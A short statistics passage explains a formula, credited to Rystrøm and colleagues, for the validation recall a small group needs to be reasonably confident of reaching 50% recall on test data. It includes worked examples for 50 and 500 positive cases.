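A small group makes it hard to tell whether its recall is above 50%. Rystrøm and colleagues give a formula for the recall that members need on validation data to be reasonably sure of reaching 50% on test data:

0.5 + ½ × z × √(1/m + 1/n),

where m and n are the numbers of positive cases from that group in the two datasets, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 50 positive cases in each, the members need a recall of about 66%. With 500 in each, 55% is enough.
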